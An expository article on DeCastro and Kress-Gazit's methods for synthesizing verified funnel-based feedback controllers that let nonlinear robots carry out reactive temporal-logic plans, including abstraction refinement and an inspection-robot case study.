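# DeCastro and Kress-Gazit on verified low-level controllers for robots with nonlinear dynamics

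## Why a correct plan can fail on a real robot

Formal synthesis computes robot controllers, so nobody has to program them by hand. A user writes the task in a precise logical language and supplies a model of the robot. An algorithm returns either a controller that provably does the task or a proof that the task is impossible for that model. The model is usually much simpler than the robot, often little more than a map of rooms and the openings between them. A real vehicle has momentum and a turning circle, so it may be unable to make a move that the map allows, in which case the proof no longer applies to the vehicle.

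Jonathan DeCastro and Hadas Kress-Gazit worked on this problem from 2013 to 2017. Kress-Gazit leads the Verifiable Robotics Research Group at Cornell University, and DeCastro completed his doctorate with her in 2017 before later joining the Toyota Research Institute. They developed ways to compute the feedback controllers that steer the robot, along with a proof that these controllers carry out the plan, including its reactions to events the robot cannot control.

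### From a task to a high-level controller

DeCastro and Kress-Gazit start from the framework in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009). The framework divides the robot's workspace into convex polygons, called regions, and for planning it represents the robot's position only by the region it is in. It also reduces each sensor's output to yes or no, and assumes that the output is always correct.

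In one of the paper's examples, a robot searches 12 regions for a target named Nemo, who can turn up in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If the robot finds him, it has to stay put with its camera on. If he disappears, it turns the camera off and goes back to searching.

The user states such a task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, where each step fixes the robot's region, its actions and its sensor readings. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the language has operators for time: $\bigcirc$ for "at the next step", $\square$ for "always" and $\diamondsuit$ for "eventually". Two formulas from the Nemo task show how they work:

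$$\square(r_1 \Rightarrow (\bigcirc r_1 \vee \bigcirc r_9)) \qquad\qquad \square\diamondsuit(r_1 \vee s_{Nemo})$$

The left one describes part of the map. Whenever the robot is in region 1, at the next step it is either still there or in the adjacent region 9. The right one is a goal that requires the robot to be in region 1 or have Nemo in view infinitely often. With one such goal for each of the four regions, the robot has to keep searching until it sees him.

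The specification has the form $\varphi^e \Rightarrow \varphi^s$, meaning that if the environment keeps its assumptions, the robot meets its requirements. Each side lists initial conditions, rules that hold at every step, and goals that must come true infinitely often. In the Nemo task, the assumptions are that the robot does not see Nemo at the start and that the sensor reading cannot change while the robot is outside the four regions. A formula of this form is called a GR(1) specification, short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". GR(1) cannot express some requirements, such as that something become true at some unknown time and then stay true forever. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that they seldom needed more than GR(1).

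Because the formula is an "if" statement, it also counts as true when the assumptions fail. The robot then no longer has to meet its goals, and it can even cause the failure itself. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. The cleaner can satisfy this requirement by parking forever where it blocks a door from opening.

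To turn the formula into a plan, the synthesis algorithm solves a game between the robot and the environment. In each round, the environment sets the sensor values within its assumed rules, and then the robot moves. The robot wins if all its goals keep coming true, or if at least one of the environment's goals does not. If the robot has a strategy that wins against every permitted play, the specification is realizable. The algorithm then returns that strategy as the high-level controller, a finite-state machine in which the sensor readings determine which state comes next.

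GR(1) makes the game practical to solve. The computation grows with the cube of the number of game states, whereas for unrestricted LTL it grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. The number of game states can still be exponential in the number of sensors, regions and actions. In 2009, computing a controller with 50,000 states took about an hour on an ordinary desktop computer.

It can be hard to see that a specification is unrealizable. In another example from the 2009 paper, a robot herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions. One rule required it to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse. A second required it to start herding any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat, and a third prohibited herding a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appear at the same moment, the robot cannot obey all three rules, so the algorithm returned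 no controller until the authors amended the rule about cats.

The high-level controller only selects the next region. An atomic controller is a feedback law that drives the robot from one region to another without leaving a permitted set of regions. The 2009 framework took its atomic controllers from earlier work by David Conner, Alfred Rizzi and Howie Choset. Their method maps a polygon onto a disk, solves Laplace's equation there to get a potential function, and maps the solution back to the polygon. The robot can then start anywhere in the polygon and follow the function's smooth slope towards the edge it should cross.

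Everything so far assumes a point robot whose equation of motion is $\dot p = u$. The command $u$ is the robot's velocity, so the robot can move in any direction immediately. Kress-Gazit and colleagues noted that other atomic controllers could extend the framework, for example to car-like vehicles, and that the guarantees would carry over if those controllers matched the map. They acknowledged that such a match is harder to achieve when the dynamics are complex and nonlinear.

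### A plan the robot cannot drive

*Dynamics-Driven Adaptive Abstraction for Reactive High-Level Mission and Motion Planning*, a 2015 conference paper by DeCastro, Raman and Kress-Gazit, opens with a small example of what happens without that match. A robot drives at constant speed and has a limited turning radius. It starts in region r1 and must visit region r2, but it must stay in r1 if it sees a person while there. The specification assumes that the robot infinitely often sees nobody, and that it never sees anyone outside r1.

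Synthesis on the plain map of regions can produce a two-state controller. The robot waits in r1 while a person is in view, then goes to r2 once the view is clear and stays there forever. This plan is logically correct, but a robot that cannot stop can stay in a region only by circling inside it, and r2 doesn't have room for that.

The task only requires the robot to visit r2, but the map also allows it to stay there. As DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, a graph of adjacent regions always allows the robot to remain in place. Standing still is therefore a legal move in the game, and nothing makes the synthesis algorithm avoid it.

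A different controller also uses a third region, r3. When no person is in view, its atomic controllers steer the robot from r1 to either r2 or r3, and the robot never has to hold its position in r2. Both controllers meet the specification, which shows that it is realizable, but only the second is implementable, meaning that verified atomic controllers can carry out all its transitions under the robot's actual dynamics.

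In general, the physical robot should simulate the discrete plan, meaning that it can carry out every transition in the plan. Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) explain this requirement, called a simulation relation, in *Synthesis for Robots*, a review of the field. For a transition from region A to region B, the robot may arrive in A at various positions, headings and speeds. From each of them, some controller has to bring it to B in finite time without passing through regions that the plan rules out. The plan need not use everything the robot can do, but one missing transition breaks the guarantee. In the example, the missing transition is the one from r2 back to r2.

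Whether a plan has such gaps depends on its discrete abstraction, the finite model of which regions the robot can reach from each region and which others it may pass through on the way. The plain map is the crudest version, and DeCastro and colleagues use a richer one in the 2015 paper. For each region and action, it lists the region where the robot will end up and every region it might enter on the way, so the model shows when a wide turn cuts through a third region. The abstraction can also change when a transition proves impossible, which is how their inspection robot later got a plan it could follow.

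### Why reacting is harder than following a path

If the plan is a fixed path, a simulation relation requires one chain of controllers, each able to start where the previous one finishes. A reactive plan branches on what the robot senses, and the event that determines the branch can occur while the robot is already heading somewhere else. The robot therefore needs to be able to "change its mind" in the middle of a motion, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues put it. So until the robot leaves its current region, every state it passes through must be a workable starting point for every other action the plan allows there.

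The point robot of 2009 can change direction in the middle of a region because its atomic controllers work from anywhere in the region and it has no momentum, so a new command takes effect immediately. It can therefore check its sensors continuously, whereas an earlier version of the framework sensed the environment only when the robot entered a new region.

A correct plan can fail on a real robot because the robot has momentum. DeCastro and colleagues consider a robot that must visit two rooms, A and B, and avoid the door between them when it is closed. On the map, if the door closes while the robot is in A, the robot stays in A. But a robot with inertia may already be too close to the door to stop in time.

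In their other example, the robot fails without a collision. A factory robot has to visit two workstations and keep out of whichever is occupied. If the stations keep switching between free and occupied while the robot is on its way, each change turns it around before it arrives, and it never reaches either. This cannot happen in the game on the map, which doesn't represent half-completed moves. There, the robot can complete a move to the next region as soon as the environment has taken its turn.

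### Tracking a simpler robot

One earlier answer was to keep planning for the simple robot and make the real one follow it. Fainekos, Girard and colleagues, among them Kress-Gazit, worked this out in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, published in 2009. Their robot has second-order dynamics, $\ddot x = u$: the command is an acceleration, with a limit $u_{max}$. The planner works with an imaginary robot at position $z$, whose command $v$ is its velocity, with a limit $v_{max}$. The real robot starts at rest on top of the imaginary one and chases it with the control law

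$$u = \frac{v}{2} - \frac{1+\alpha}{4\alpha}(x-z) - \dot x$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer picks. The first term follows the imaginary robot's velocity, the second pulls the real robot towards it, and the third acts as a brake.

The proof that the chase never falls far behind is short. Measure the mismatch by

$$Q = \|x-z\|^2 + \alpha\,\|x-z+2\dot x\|^2$$

Under the control law, $Q$ changes at the rate $-Q - 2(x-z)\cdot v$, which is at most $\sqrt{Q}\,(2v_{max} - \sqrt{Q})$. Once $\sqrt{Q}$ reaches $2v_{max}$, this upper bound is zero or negative, so the mismatch cannot grow. Since $Q$ starts at zero, the two robots are never more than $2v_{max}$ apart. For this to hold, the robot's acceleration limit $u_{max}$ must be large enough, which means at least 0.5475 when $v_{max} = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 100$.

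The planner then makes the specification stricter by shrinking every region the robot must visit, and enlarging every region it must avoid, by slightly more than the tracking error. If the imaginary robot satisfies the stricter specification, the real one satisfies the original. One test was a tour of four areas in a workspace about 100 units wide. A speed limit of 0.5 gave a margin of about one unit, and the two robots followed almost identical trajectories. Another benefit is that the planner searches a two-dimensional space of positions instead of a four-dimensional space of positions and velocities.

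The margin grows with speed, though. The paper's second example has a speed limit of 3, which makes the margin six units on every side. A target area less than 12 units across would then shrink to nothing.

The approach leaves most of the problem unsolved for general nonlinear robots. The control law needs a robot that can accelerate in any direction, and a car cannot accelerate sideways. Other dynamics would need their own tracking law with its own proven bound. Fainekos and colleagues left robots with such constraints to future work, along with reactive planning. Their plan is fixed before the robot moves, so it cannot change in response to what the robot senses along the way.

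Shrinking regions by the tracking error also has a problem in principle, as the turning-radius robot shows. If the imaginary robot stops, a real robot that cannot stop has to circle around it, so the tracking error can never be guaranteed to be smaller than the turning radius. Since r2 is too small for the robot to circle in, shrinking it by that radius leaves nothing, and the planner would reject a visit that the robot can make by driving through.

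Another option is to build the dynamics into the abstraction from the start, by laying a fine grid over all the robot's states and commands and computing which cells can follow which. This covers many nonlinear systems, but DeCastro and colleagues object that such abstractions often require a lot of computation. In an earlier paper, *Guaranteeing reactive high-level behaviors for robots with complex dynamics*, DeCastro and Kress-Gazit (2013) instead started from the high-level plan and computed controllers for the motions it required, each with a funnel, a set of states that the robot provably stays inside while the controller runs. They tested this on a unicycle model with limits on its commands.

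## A library of funnel controllers that lets the robot change its mind

DeCastro and Kress-Gazit presented their funnel-based controllers in the 2013 conference paper and in a 2015 journal article, *Synthesis of nonlinear continuous controllers for verifiably-correct high-level, reactive behaviors*. The description here follows the 2015 conference paper by DeCastro and colleagues, which restates the article's method.

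For a transition from region $r_i$ to region $r_j$, the atomic controller $\kappa_{ij}$ must bring the robot into $r_j$ within a finite time $T_{ij}$. It works from a limited set of starting states. If the robot starts inside the controller's funnel at time zero, $\mathcal L_{ij}(0)$, it is inside $\mathcal L_{ij}(t)$ at every time $t$ until the motion ends. The papers also call the funnel a reach set or a reach tube.

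### Where funnels come from

Matthew Mason introduced the funnel as a metaphor in 1985, for mechanical guideways that gather objects from many starting positions into a few final ones. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek applied it to feedback controllers in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (1999). Their robot had to use a flat paddle to bat a thrown ball past an obstacle and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. No single control law could handle every position and speed of the ball, but the researchers had a set of laws that each brought the ball to a particular goal from a limited range of states. If one law's goal lies within the range of another, the robot can switch to the other law when the ball gets there. In a method they called sequential composition, Burridge and colleagues worked backwards from the final goal, assigning a law to every state from which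 some chain of switches leads to that goal.

The weak point was finding the mouth of each funnel, the set of states from which the controller works. In *LQR-Trees*, Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009) noted that this was hard for nonlinear systems, whether by calculation or trial and error, and showed that sum-of-squares programming could do it. Their algorithm grows a tree of trajectories backwards from a goal and computes a funnel around each one. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the funnels eventually cover the states from which the goal is reachable. DeCastro and Kress-Gazit adapted LQR-trees to plans that react to events.

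### Computing one funnel

The first step is to find a nominal trajectory $x_0(t)$ and the commands that produce it. The trajectory must obey the robot's dynamics and go from $r_i$ to $r_j$ without leaving the permitted regions.

A robot never starts exactly on this trajectory, so the second step adds feedback. Write $\bar x = x - x_0(t)$ for the robot's deviation from the trajectory and $\bar u$ for the correction to its command. Close to the trajectory, the dynamics are roughly linear, $\dot{\bar x} \approx A(t)\bar x + B(t)\bar u$. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the feedback law that minimizes the accumulated cost $\bar x^\top Q \bar x + \bar u^\top R \bar u$ for such a system, where the designer picks $Q$ and $R$ to weigh deviations against control effort. The law is $\bar u = -R^{-1}B^\top S\,\bar x$, and the matrix $S(t)$ comes from integrating

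$$-\dot S = Q - SBR^{-1}B^\top S + SA + A^\top S$$

backwards from the end of the trajectory.

The regulator is optimal for the linear approximation, but the real dynamics are nonlinear, and far from the trajectory the feedback may fail. The third step finds out how far it can be trusted. It uses a quadratic Lyapunov function $V(x,t)$, which is zero on the trajectory and grows with the deviation. Tedrake and colleagues used $V = \bar x^\top S \bar x$, the cost that the regulator still expects to pay. The funnel at time $t$ is the set of states where $V(x,t) \le \rho(t)$, an ellipsoid whose size depends on $\rho$. It is a valid funnel if

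$$V(x,t) = \rho(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{dV}{dt} \le \frac{d\rho}{dt}$$

In words, whenever the robot is on the funnel's boundary, $V$ must rise no faster than the boundary does, or fall at least as fast if the funnel is narrowing. The robot cannot escape without crossing the boundary, and this condition prevents that. Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, uses Nagumo's theorem on invariant sets to prove this in full for sufficiently smooth dynamics and boundaries.

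Consider a one-dimensional example, made up for illustration and not taken from the papers, in which the deviation under feedback follows $\dot x = -x + x^3$. Near zero, the first term pulls the robot back to its trajectory, but beyond $|x| = 1$ the cubic term is larger and the deviation grows. With $V = x^2$, we get $dV/dt = -2V + 2V^2$. A candidate funnel is $\rho(t) = 0.5e^{-t}$, for which $d\rho/dt = -\rho$. On the boundary, where $V = \rho$, the condition becomes $-2\rho + 2\rho^2 \le -\rho$, which reduces to $\rho \le 0.5$. The funnel is valid because $\rho$ starts at 0.5 and then decreases. Its half-width, $\sqrt{\rho}$, falls from 0.707 at the start to 0.316 at $t = \ln 5$.

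A wider funnel with the same shape, $\rho(t) = 0.8e^{-t}$, fails. At its edge, $V$ initially falls at a rate of 0.32 while $\rho$ falls at 0.8, so the boundary moves inward faster than the robot does.

With several state variables, the inequality has to hold at every point of an ellipsoid's surface, and checking points one by one can never prove that. Sum-of-squares programming replaces the check with algebra. It first needs polynomial dynamics, which usually means a Taylor approximation. It then searches for a polynomial $\lambda$ such that

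$$\dot\rho - \dot V - \lambda\,(\rho - V)$$

is a sum of squares and therefore never negative. On the boundary $\rho - V$ is zero, so the term with $\lambda$ vanishes and what remains is the required inequality. In the example, $\lambda = 2x^2 - 1$ turns the whole expression into $(1 - 2\rho)x^2$, which is a square whenever $\rho \le 0.5$. A computer finds such multipliers with a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem for which reliable solvers exist. DeCastro and colleagues search for the largest funnels that satisfy the constraints, because larger funnels cover more of the workspace.

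### Fitting the funnels together

The robot can use these controllers in sequence only if the funnels fit together. Let $I_j$ be the set of regions that the plan may choose next when the robot is in $r_j$, and let $\mathcal L_{jk}$, written without a time, be the set of all states that the funnel from $r_j$ to $r_k$ contains at some point. The robot can join a funnel partway along, since the boundary condition keeps it inside from then on.

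Sequential composition requires that

$$\mathcal L_{ij}(T_{ij}) \subseteq \bigcap_{k \in I_j} \mathcal L_{jk}$$

so each funnel must end inside the funnels of all the actions that may follow. In the example, the funnel's exit has a half-width of 0.316. It fits into a next funnel with a half-width of 0.4, but not into one of 0.3, because a robot arriving at 0.31 would have no verified controller.

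Reactive composition covers the time before the robot leaves $r_j$. For every $k$ in $I_j$,

$$\mathcal L_{jk} \cap r_j \subseteq \bigcap_{k' \in I_j} \mathcal L_{jk'}$$

A robot on its way to one region is then always inside the funnels that lead to the others, so it can change destination at any moment. DeCastro and Kress-Gazit impose this condition only on transitions that depend on the environment, because only the environment makes the robot change course.

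The formula applies to every pair of actions in both directions, so all the funnels leaving $r_j$ must cover exactly the same part of $r_j$. Suppose that in the example two actions leave one region, with funnels of half-width 0.707 and 0.4. A robot at 0.6 could carry out one action but could not switch to the other, so reactive composition fails until the wider funnel is trimmed to 0.4. The trimmed funnel, $\rho(t) = 0.16e^{-t}$, is still valid because it stays below 0.5. But an earlier motion that ends with a half-width of 0.5, which fit the wider funnel, must now end within 0.4.

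One way to avoid this is to track when a switch is possible. In *Timed-automata abstraction of switched dynamical systems using control invariants*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2017) allow a switch from one funnel to another only when the current cross-section fits inside some cross-section of the new funnel. They encode these times in a timed automaton, a finite-state machine with clocks, which existing software can use to solve the game against the environment. The funnels no longer have to coincide, but the planner has to track clocks as well as regions. For linear dynamics, Bouyer and colleagues construct the funnels analytically. For general nonlinear dynamics, they estimate them from simulations without a formal proof, and so lose the certificate that DeCastro and Kress-Gazit wanted.

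### Why the motion follows the plan

Suppose the robot is in $r_j$, inside the funnel of its current action. If no sensor reading changes the plan's choice of action, the controller finishes the motion. The funnel keeps the robot in permitted regions and brings it to the next region in finite time, and by sequential composition it arrives inside a funnel for every action the plan may choose there. If a reading changes the choice while the robot is still in $r_j$, reactive composition means the robot is already inside the new action's funnel, so the new controller can take over immediately. In both cases the robot is again inside the funnel of its current action, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

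The robot therefore always has a verified controller for whatever the plan requires, a property that DeCastro and colleagues call non-blocking. The robot passes through the regions in an order that the high-level controller allows, and synthesis has already guaranteed that every such order satisfies the specification.

Reaching goals also requires motions to end. In the specification, the robot controls when a motion starts and the environment controls when it completes, on the assumption that every motion eventually completes unless the robot changes its mind. This assumption holds for the physical robot because the time $T_{ij}$ is finite. The model sets no limit on how long a motion takes, so the game now allows the environment to keep turning the robot back, as in the factory example, and the planner has to find a strategy that handles this.

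The proof assumes that the robot starts inside a funnel for its first action, knows its own state, and switches controllers without delay. It also assumes that the sensors are correct, that the environment behaves as assumed in the specification, and that the certificates hold for the actual robot's dynamics, including its command limits. DeCastro and colleagues note that the framework extends naturally to robots subject to disturbances, in which case the funnel must hold for every disturbance in the model.

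The unicycle in the 2013 demonstration carried out tasks written in LTL. Its model has three state variables, the position $(x, y)$ and the heading $\theta$. At forward speed $v$, the position changes with velocity $v\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, while the heading changes at a rate $\omega$ that the controller commands separately. The robot moves only in the direction it faces, and a limit on its turning rate $\omega$ gives it a minimum turning circle at any given speed. DeCastro and Kress-Gazit computed the funnels by solving a series of sum-of-squares problems, and composed these funnels so that every trajectory inside them carried out the required behavior.

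### What the certificates cost

An obvious objection to this method is that sum-of-squares certificates take a long time to compute. Jaffar's 2026 timings are for a program that alternates between searching for the multipliers and searching for $V$ and $\rho$, because solving for all of them at once is not a convex problem. For a unicycle, one round took about 8 seconds with multipliers of degree 2 and 31 seconds with degree 6. The calculation converged in four rounds, so a funnel took roughly two minutes at the higher degree. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, one round took 4.6 minutes with degree 2, and with degree 4 it didn't finish on his computer. A library needs at least one funnel for every transition, and the designer may have to recompute some funnels to meet the composition conditions.

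Part of this computing time is avoidable. For the unicycle and for a cart balancing a pole, the solver took at most 6.4 percent of the time. Nearly all the rest went into constructing the semidefinite program, whose structure is the same in every round, so a better implementation could construct it once. For the quadrotor, the solver's share was 9 to 20 percent, and it rises quickly with the number of state variables.

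Jaffar also reduces the work of checking whether funnels fit together. He requires every funnel to accept a fixed set of deviations at its start and to end inside a smaller fixed set, so any two funnels whose nominal trajectories meet compose automatically. This is enough for sequential composition, but reactive composition also involves the states in the middle of a motion, which the two sets do not constrain.

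The certificates are also conservative and can reject controllers that work. Some polynomials are never negative and yet are not sums of squares, and a search with multipliers of a fixed degree can miss a proof that exists. Tedrake and colleagues also pointed to ellipsoids, which can only approximate the true set of safe states. The one-dimensional example has a similar gap. Solving its equation exactly shows that a robot starting at 0.707 is within 0.196 of the trajectory by $t = \ln 5$, well inside the next funnel, which has a half-width of 0.3. With the chosen $\rho$, the certificate guarantees only a distance of 0.316, so the composition fails. A better $\rho$ would close the gap here, but for a real robot nobody knows the exact solution to aim for. More computation helps only a little. When Jaffar raised the multipliers from degree 2 to degree 6, the unicycle's funnel shrank by 3.8 percent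 and the computation took four times as long.

The certificates can also be too optimistic, which is a more serious problem for a method meant to provide proof. Jaffar's certificates hold for a Taylor approximation of the dynamics, and only at selected times along the trajectory. They also neglect small numerical errors in the trajectory itself. He tested 39,000 boundary points on each of three unicycle funnels against the true dynamics and found no violations, which is good evidence but not a proof. His feedback law can also command more than the robot's limits allow inside the certified funnel, though he describes this as rare.

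Kim, Elango and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization-based Constrained Funnel Synthesis for Systems with Lipschitz Nonlinearities*, account for command limits by computing a second funnel for the commands and requiring it to stay within the limits. They avoid sums of squares by treating the nonlinear part of the dynamics as a bounded uncertainty, so their method also covers bounded disturbances. They acknowledge that this treatment can be conservative in its own way.

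### Choosing the funnel first

Another response is to reverse the order of work. Instead of designing a controller and then looking for its funnel, the designer draws the funnel first and uses a formula that forces the robot to stay inside. Das and Jagtap (2023), in *Funnel-based Control for Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications*, do this for tasks in which the robot must reach a target, avoid unsafe sets and stay within bounds. For each state variable, the funnel has a lower wall $\rho_L(t)$ and an upper wall $\rho_U(t)$. The controller computes

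$$e = \frac{2x - \rho_U - \rho_L}{\rho_U - \rho_L}, \qquad \varepsilon = \ln\frac{1+e}{1-e}$$

Here $e$ is 0 in the middle of the funnel and reaches $\pm 1$ at the walls, where $\varepsilon$ becomes infinite. The main term of the command pushes the robot back towards the middle with a strength proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-e^2)$. Das and Jagtap bend the funnel's walls around any obstacle it would otherwise run into. The robot only has to evaluate a formula, so it avoids the optimization and the computation that goes with it.

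The proof assumes that the push has no upper limit, but a real motor has one. By this formula, the push at 99 percent of the way to the wall is about 180 times as strong as at the halfway point. The proof also needs at least as many independent commands as state variables, so it does not cover the unicycle robot in the 2013 demonstration, which has two commands and three state variables.

Later work has extended this approach to temporal logic. In *Spatiotemporal Tubes based Controller Synthesis against Omega-Regular Specifications for Unknown Systems*, Bayezeed, Das and Jagtap (2025) handle every task that LTL can express, including tasks that GR(1) cannot, for robots with unknown dynamics and bounded disturbances. Their method translates the task into an automaton, picks one sequence of steps that satisfies it, and builds a tube, their word for a funnel, for each step. They tested it in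 simulation on a two-joint arm and on a three-wheeled robot that can drive in any direction. The method does not yet handle limits on commands, which they leave to future work, and the robot still needs enough independent commands. Their tasks also contain no events outside the robot's control, and the robot settles on one sequence before it starts, so the method does not involve reactive composition.

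Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, separate the tube from the control law. Signal temporal logic can express deadlines and conditions on measured quantities, and they show that any law that keeps the system inside the tube carries out the task. This lets them treat both a quadrotor and a differential-drive robot, which, like the unicycle, cannot move sideways. But the vehicle's limits still matter when finding a law that keeps it in the tube. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) replaces the formula with a policy learned from rewards based on the tube. This needs no model of the dynamics, but a high reward in training does not by itself prove that the robot will stay inside the tube from every starting state.

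Of these methods, the one in *Real-Time Spatiotemporal Tubes for Dynamic Unsafe Sets* (2025) comes closest to letting a robot react. It computes tubes while the robot is moving, so they can bend around moving unsafe sets, but the robot's task stays the same throughout. The paper leaves temporal-logic tasks and explicit limits on commands to future work.

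## An inspection robot whose plan had to fit its dynamics

The funnel library is built for a fixed plan. If no funnel exists for one of the plan's transitions, the plan can't be implemented, even though another plan for the same task might be. In their 2015 conference paper, DeCastro and colleagues use each such failure to correct the discrete abstraction, then synthesize a new plan from it. They borrowed the idea from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a verification technique that starts with a crude model and adds detail only where the analysis fails.

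### Correcting the abstraction

The user supplies the first abstraction, which can take any form as long as the specification is realizable on it. The plain map is a reasonable choice, where a robot moving between two neighboring regions enters no other region. Synthesis produces a plan, and the program then tries to build a controller and a funnel for each of the plan's transitions.

Suppose it has a controller from $r_i$ to $r_j$ but cannot find one that continues to $r_k$ within the permitted regions. It then drops the restriction on regions and solves a different problem:

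$$\min\ \mathrm{vol}(\mathcal L_{jk}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal L_{ij}(T_{ij}) \subseteq \mathcal L_{jk}, \quad \mathcal L_{jk}(T_{jk}) \subset r_k, \quad \mathcal L_{jk} \subset W$$

The new funnel must accept every state in which the previous motion can end, and it must finish in the target region. It must stay inside the workspace $W$ but may cross any region on the way.

This attempt minimizes the funnel's volume, where the first maximized it, because the program will record every region the funnel touches as one the robot might enter. Each extra region gives the environment another move in the synthesis game, which makes the game harder for the robot to win. Volume is only a proxy for the number of regions, since a long thin funnel can cross more of them than a short wide one.

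If the program finds such a funnel, it keeps the transition and adds the extra regions to the abstraction. If it finds none, it deletes the transition. The program also has to change the assumption that every motion eventually completes, or the plan could depend on the robot finishing a move that it has no controller for.

The program then runs synthesis again. The new plan may still use the wide turn, if the task permits the robot to enter the regions the turn crosses, or it may take another route. The program keeps funnels from earlier rounds in the library, so it doesn't compute them twice. The loop ends when every transition in the plan has a controller, or when the specification is no longer realizable on the corrected abstraction. If the specification is unrealizable, the user can revise it, a step that DeCastro and colleagues automated in separate work.

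The loop doesn't depend on LQR-trees. Any method would do if it can bound the robot's motion over a finite time.

### Why the robot's previous region matters

Knowing which region a robot is in doesn't tell you its heading, but whether it has room to turn can depend on that heading. The robot's previous region is often a good clue to its heading. In one of the paper's illustrations, a robot in $r_5$ has to go to $r_2$. If it came from $r_7$, it can do so without touching any other region, but if it came from $r_4$, the smallest funnel also crosses $r_3$ and $r_6$.

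Adding $r_3$ and $r_6$ to the transition in general would penalize the robot that came from $r_7$, which has no need of them. The program therefore adds a memory proposition, $m_4$, which becomes true when the robot enters $r_4$ and stays true until it has left both $r_4$ and $r_5$. Write $a_2$ for "the robot is running a controller towards $r_2$". The new rule is

$$\square\big(m_4 \wedge r_5 \wedge a_2 \Rightarrow \bigcirc(r_5 \vee r_2 \vee r_3 \vee r_6)\big)$$

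The old rule, which allows only $r_5$ and $r_2$ at the next step, must then apply only when $m_4$ is false. Otherwise it would still exclude $r_3$ and $r_6$.

The same scheme could record two or more previous regions. DeCastro and colleagues recorded only one to limit the computation, accepting a more conservative abstraction. Two robots that both came from $r_4$ get the same rule, even if they had entered $r_4$ from opposite sides.

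### The inspection task

DeCastro and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that inspects a structure for defects. The robot is a unicycle with three state variables, like the one in the 2013 demonstration, but its forward speed is fixed, so it cannot stop and can control only its turning rate.

The map has nine regions, which include the starting region R1 and the targets T1 to T4. As long as the robot sees no defect, it has to keep visiting all four targets. If it sees a defect at one of them, it has to mark the defect by remaining at that target, and it must never enter the others. The specification assumes that the robot can see a defect only from the target itself or from an immediately neighboring region, and that there is never more than one defect at a time. (The formula printed for the last assumption contains a slip. Read literally, it holds only when exactly three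 targets have defects.)

The first abstraction was the plain map, and the first failure came at T1. The plan included a transition from T1 back to T1 for a robot that had arrived from the region S1. On the map this means staying put, but the robot would have to circle inside T1, and no funnel for that motion fits inside the region. When the program dropped the restriction on regions, it found a controller that drives the robot out of T1, through R1 and back into T1. It then recorded that a robot from S1 that tries to stay in T1 may also pass through R1 and S1.

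The corrected transition still lets the robot do its task, because a robot that has found a defect at T1 must keep out of the other three targets, and neither R1 nor S1 is a target. The robot "remains" at the defect by returning to it repeatedly. The next two corrections were both for T2, which is too small for the robot to maneuver in, and the program again added neighboring regions. With the finished abstraction, the robot carried out the task in a run where it found a defect in T2.

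The program needed seven realizability checks and 57 minutes on a laptop, and it added five memory propositions. Each new proposition made synthesis slower:

| Memory propositions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one synthesis run (seconds) | under 1 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 31.1 | 80.3 |

These six times add up to about two minutes, so almost all of the 57 minutes went into the atomic controllers. But the time grew by a factor of about 2.7 with each added proposition from one to five, and at that rate a run with ten would take more than three hours. A bigger map with more tight corners could therefore make synthesis the bottleneck.

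It is hard to predict how many corrections a task will need. DeCastro and colleagues give a worst-case bound that grows with the number of regions and with the square of the number of possible sensor readings. For nine regions and four defect sensors, the bound is roughly 2,300 region lists to compute. They call it very conservative, and the seven checks support this, although they cover only one robot on one map. They left experiments on a physical robot and comparisons with other methods to future work.

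Kress-Gazit and colleagues' 2018 review describes related methods that use an ordinary motion planner instead of funnels. The planner searches for a path between two regions, and if it fails, the program removes that transition and synthesizes again. This works well for robots with many state variables. But a single path doesn't provide a set of states from which the robot can safely switch to another action, so these methods offer weaker guarantees or none.

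### Redrawing the regions

The 2015 algorithm never changes the user's division of the workspace. DeCastro and colleagues decided against splitting a region when the robot can make a transition from only part of it, because every split adds variables to the synthesis problem, with no limit on how many.

A year later, however, DeCastro and Kress-Gazit (2016), in *Nonlinear Controller Synthesis and Automatic Workspace Partitioning for Reactive High-Level Behaviors*, turned to partitioning the workspace automatically. The 2018 review groups this paper with the 2015 algorithm as work that automatically revises an abstraction to suit the robot's dynamics. It cites the paper on reactive composition and for the point that if no set of verified controllers can cover a region, both the region and the specification need refining. MaRDI, a database of mathematical research, lists barrier certificates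 among the paper's keywords. These are functions that prove a system can never get from its starting states into a prohibited set.

A memory proposition gives the planner a record of where the robot came from, while a finer partition gives it a more exact location for the robot. Both make the synthesis problem larger. According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, an abstraction that is too fine makes synthesis intractable, while one that is too coarse does not match the physical robot well enough for the guarantees to be realistic.

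### What it means when the algorithm finds nothing

A synthesis algorithm is sound if every controller it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a controller whenever one exists. GR(1) synthesis on a finite model is both sound and complete.

DeCastro and colleagues say their algorithm is sound but not complete because the funnels are conservative. The program may record regions that the robot would never enter, or fail to fit a funnel where a controller would have worked. In the second case, the program deletes a transition that the robot can make, and later plans cannot use it. The one-step memory adds to the problem because it permits environment moves that the real robot's motion would rule out.

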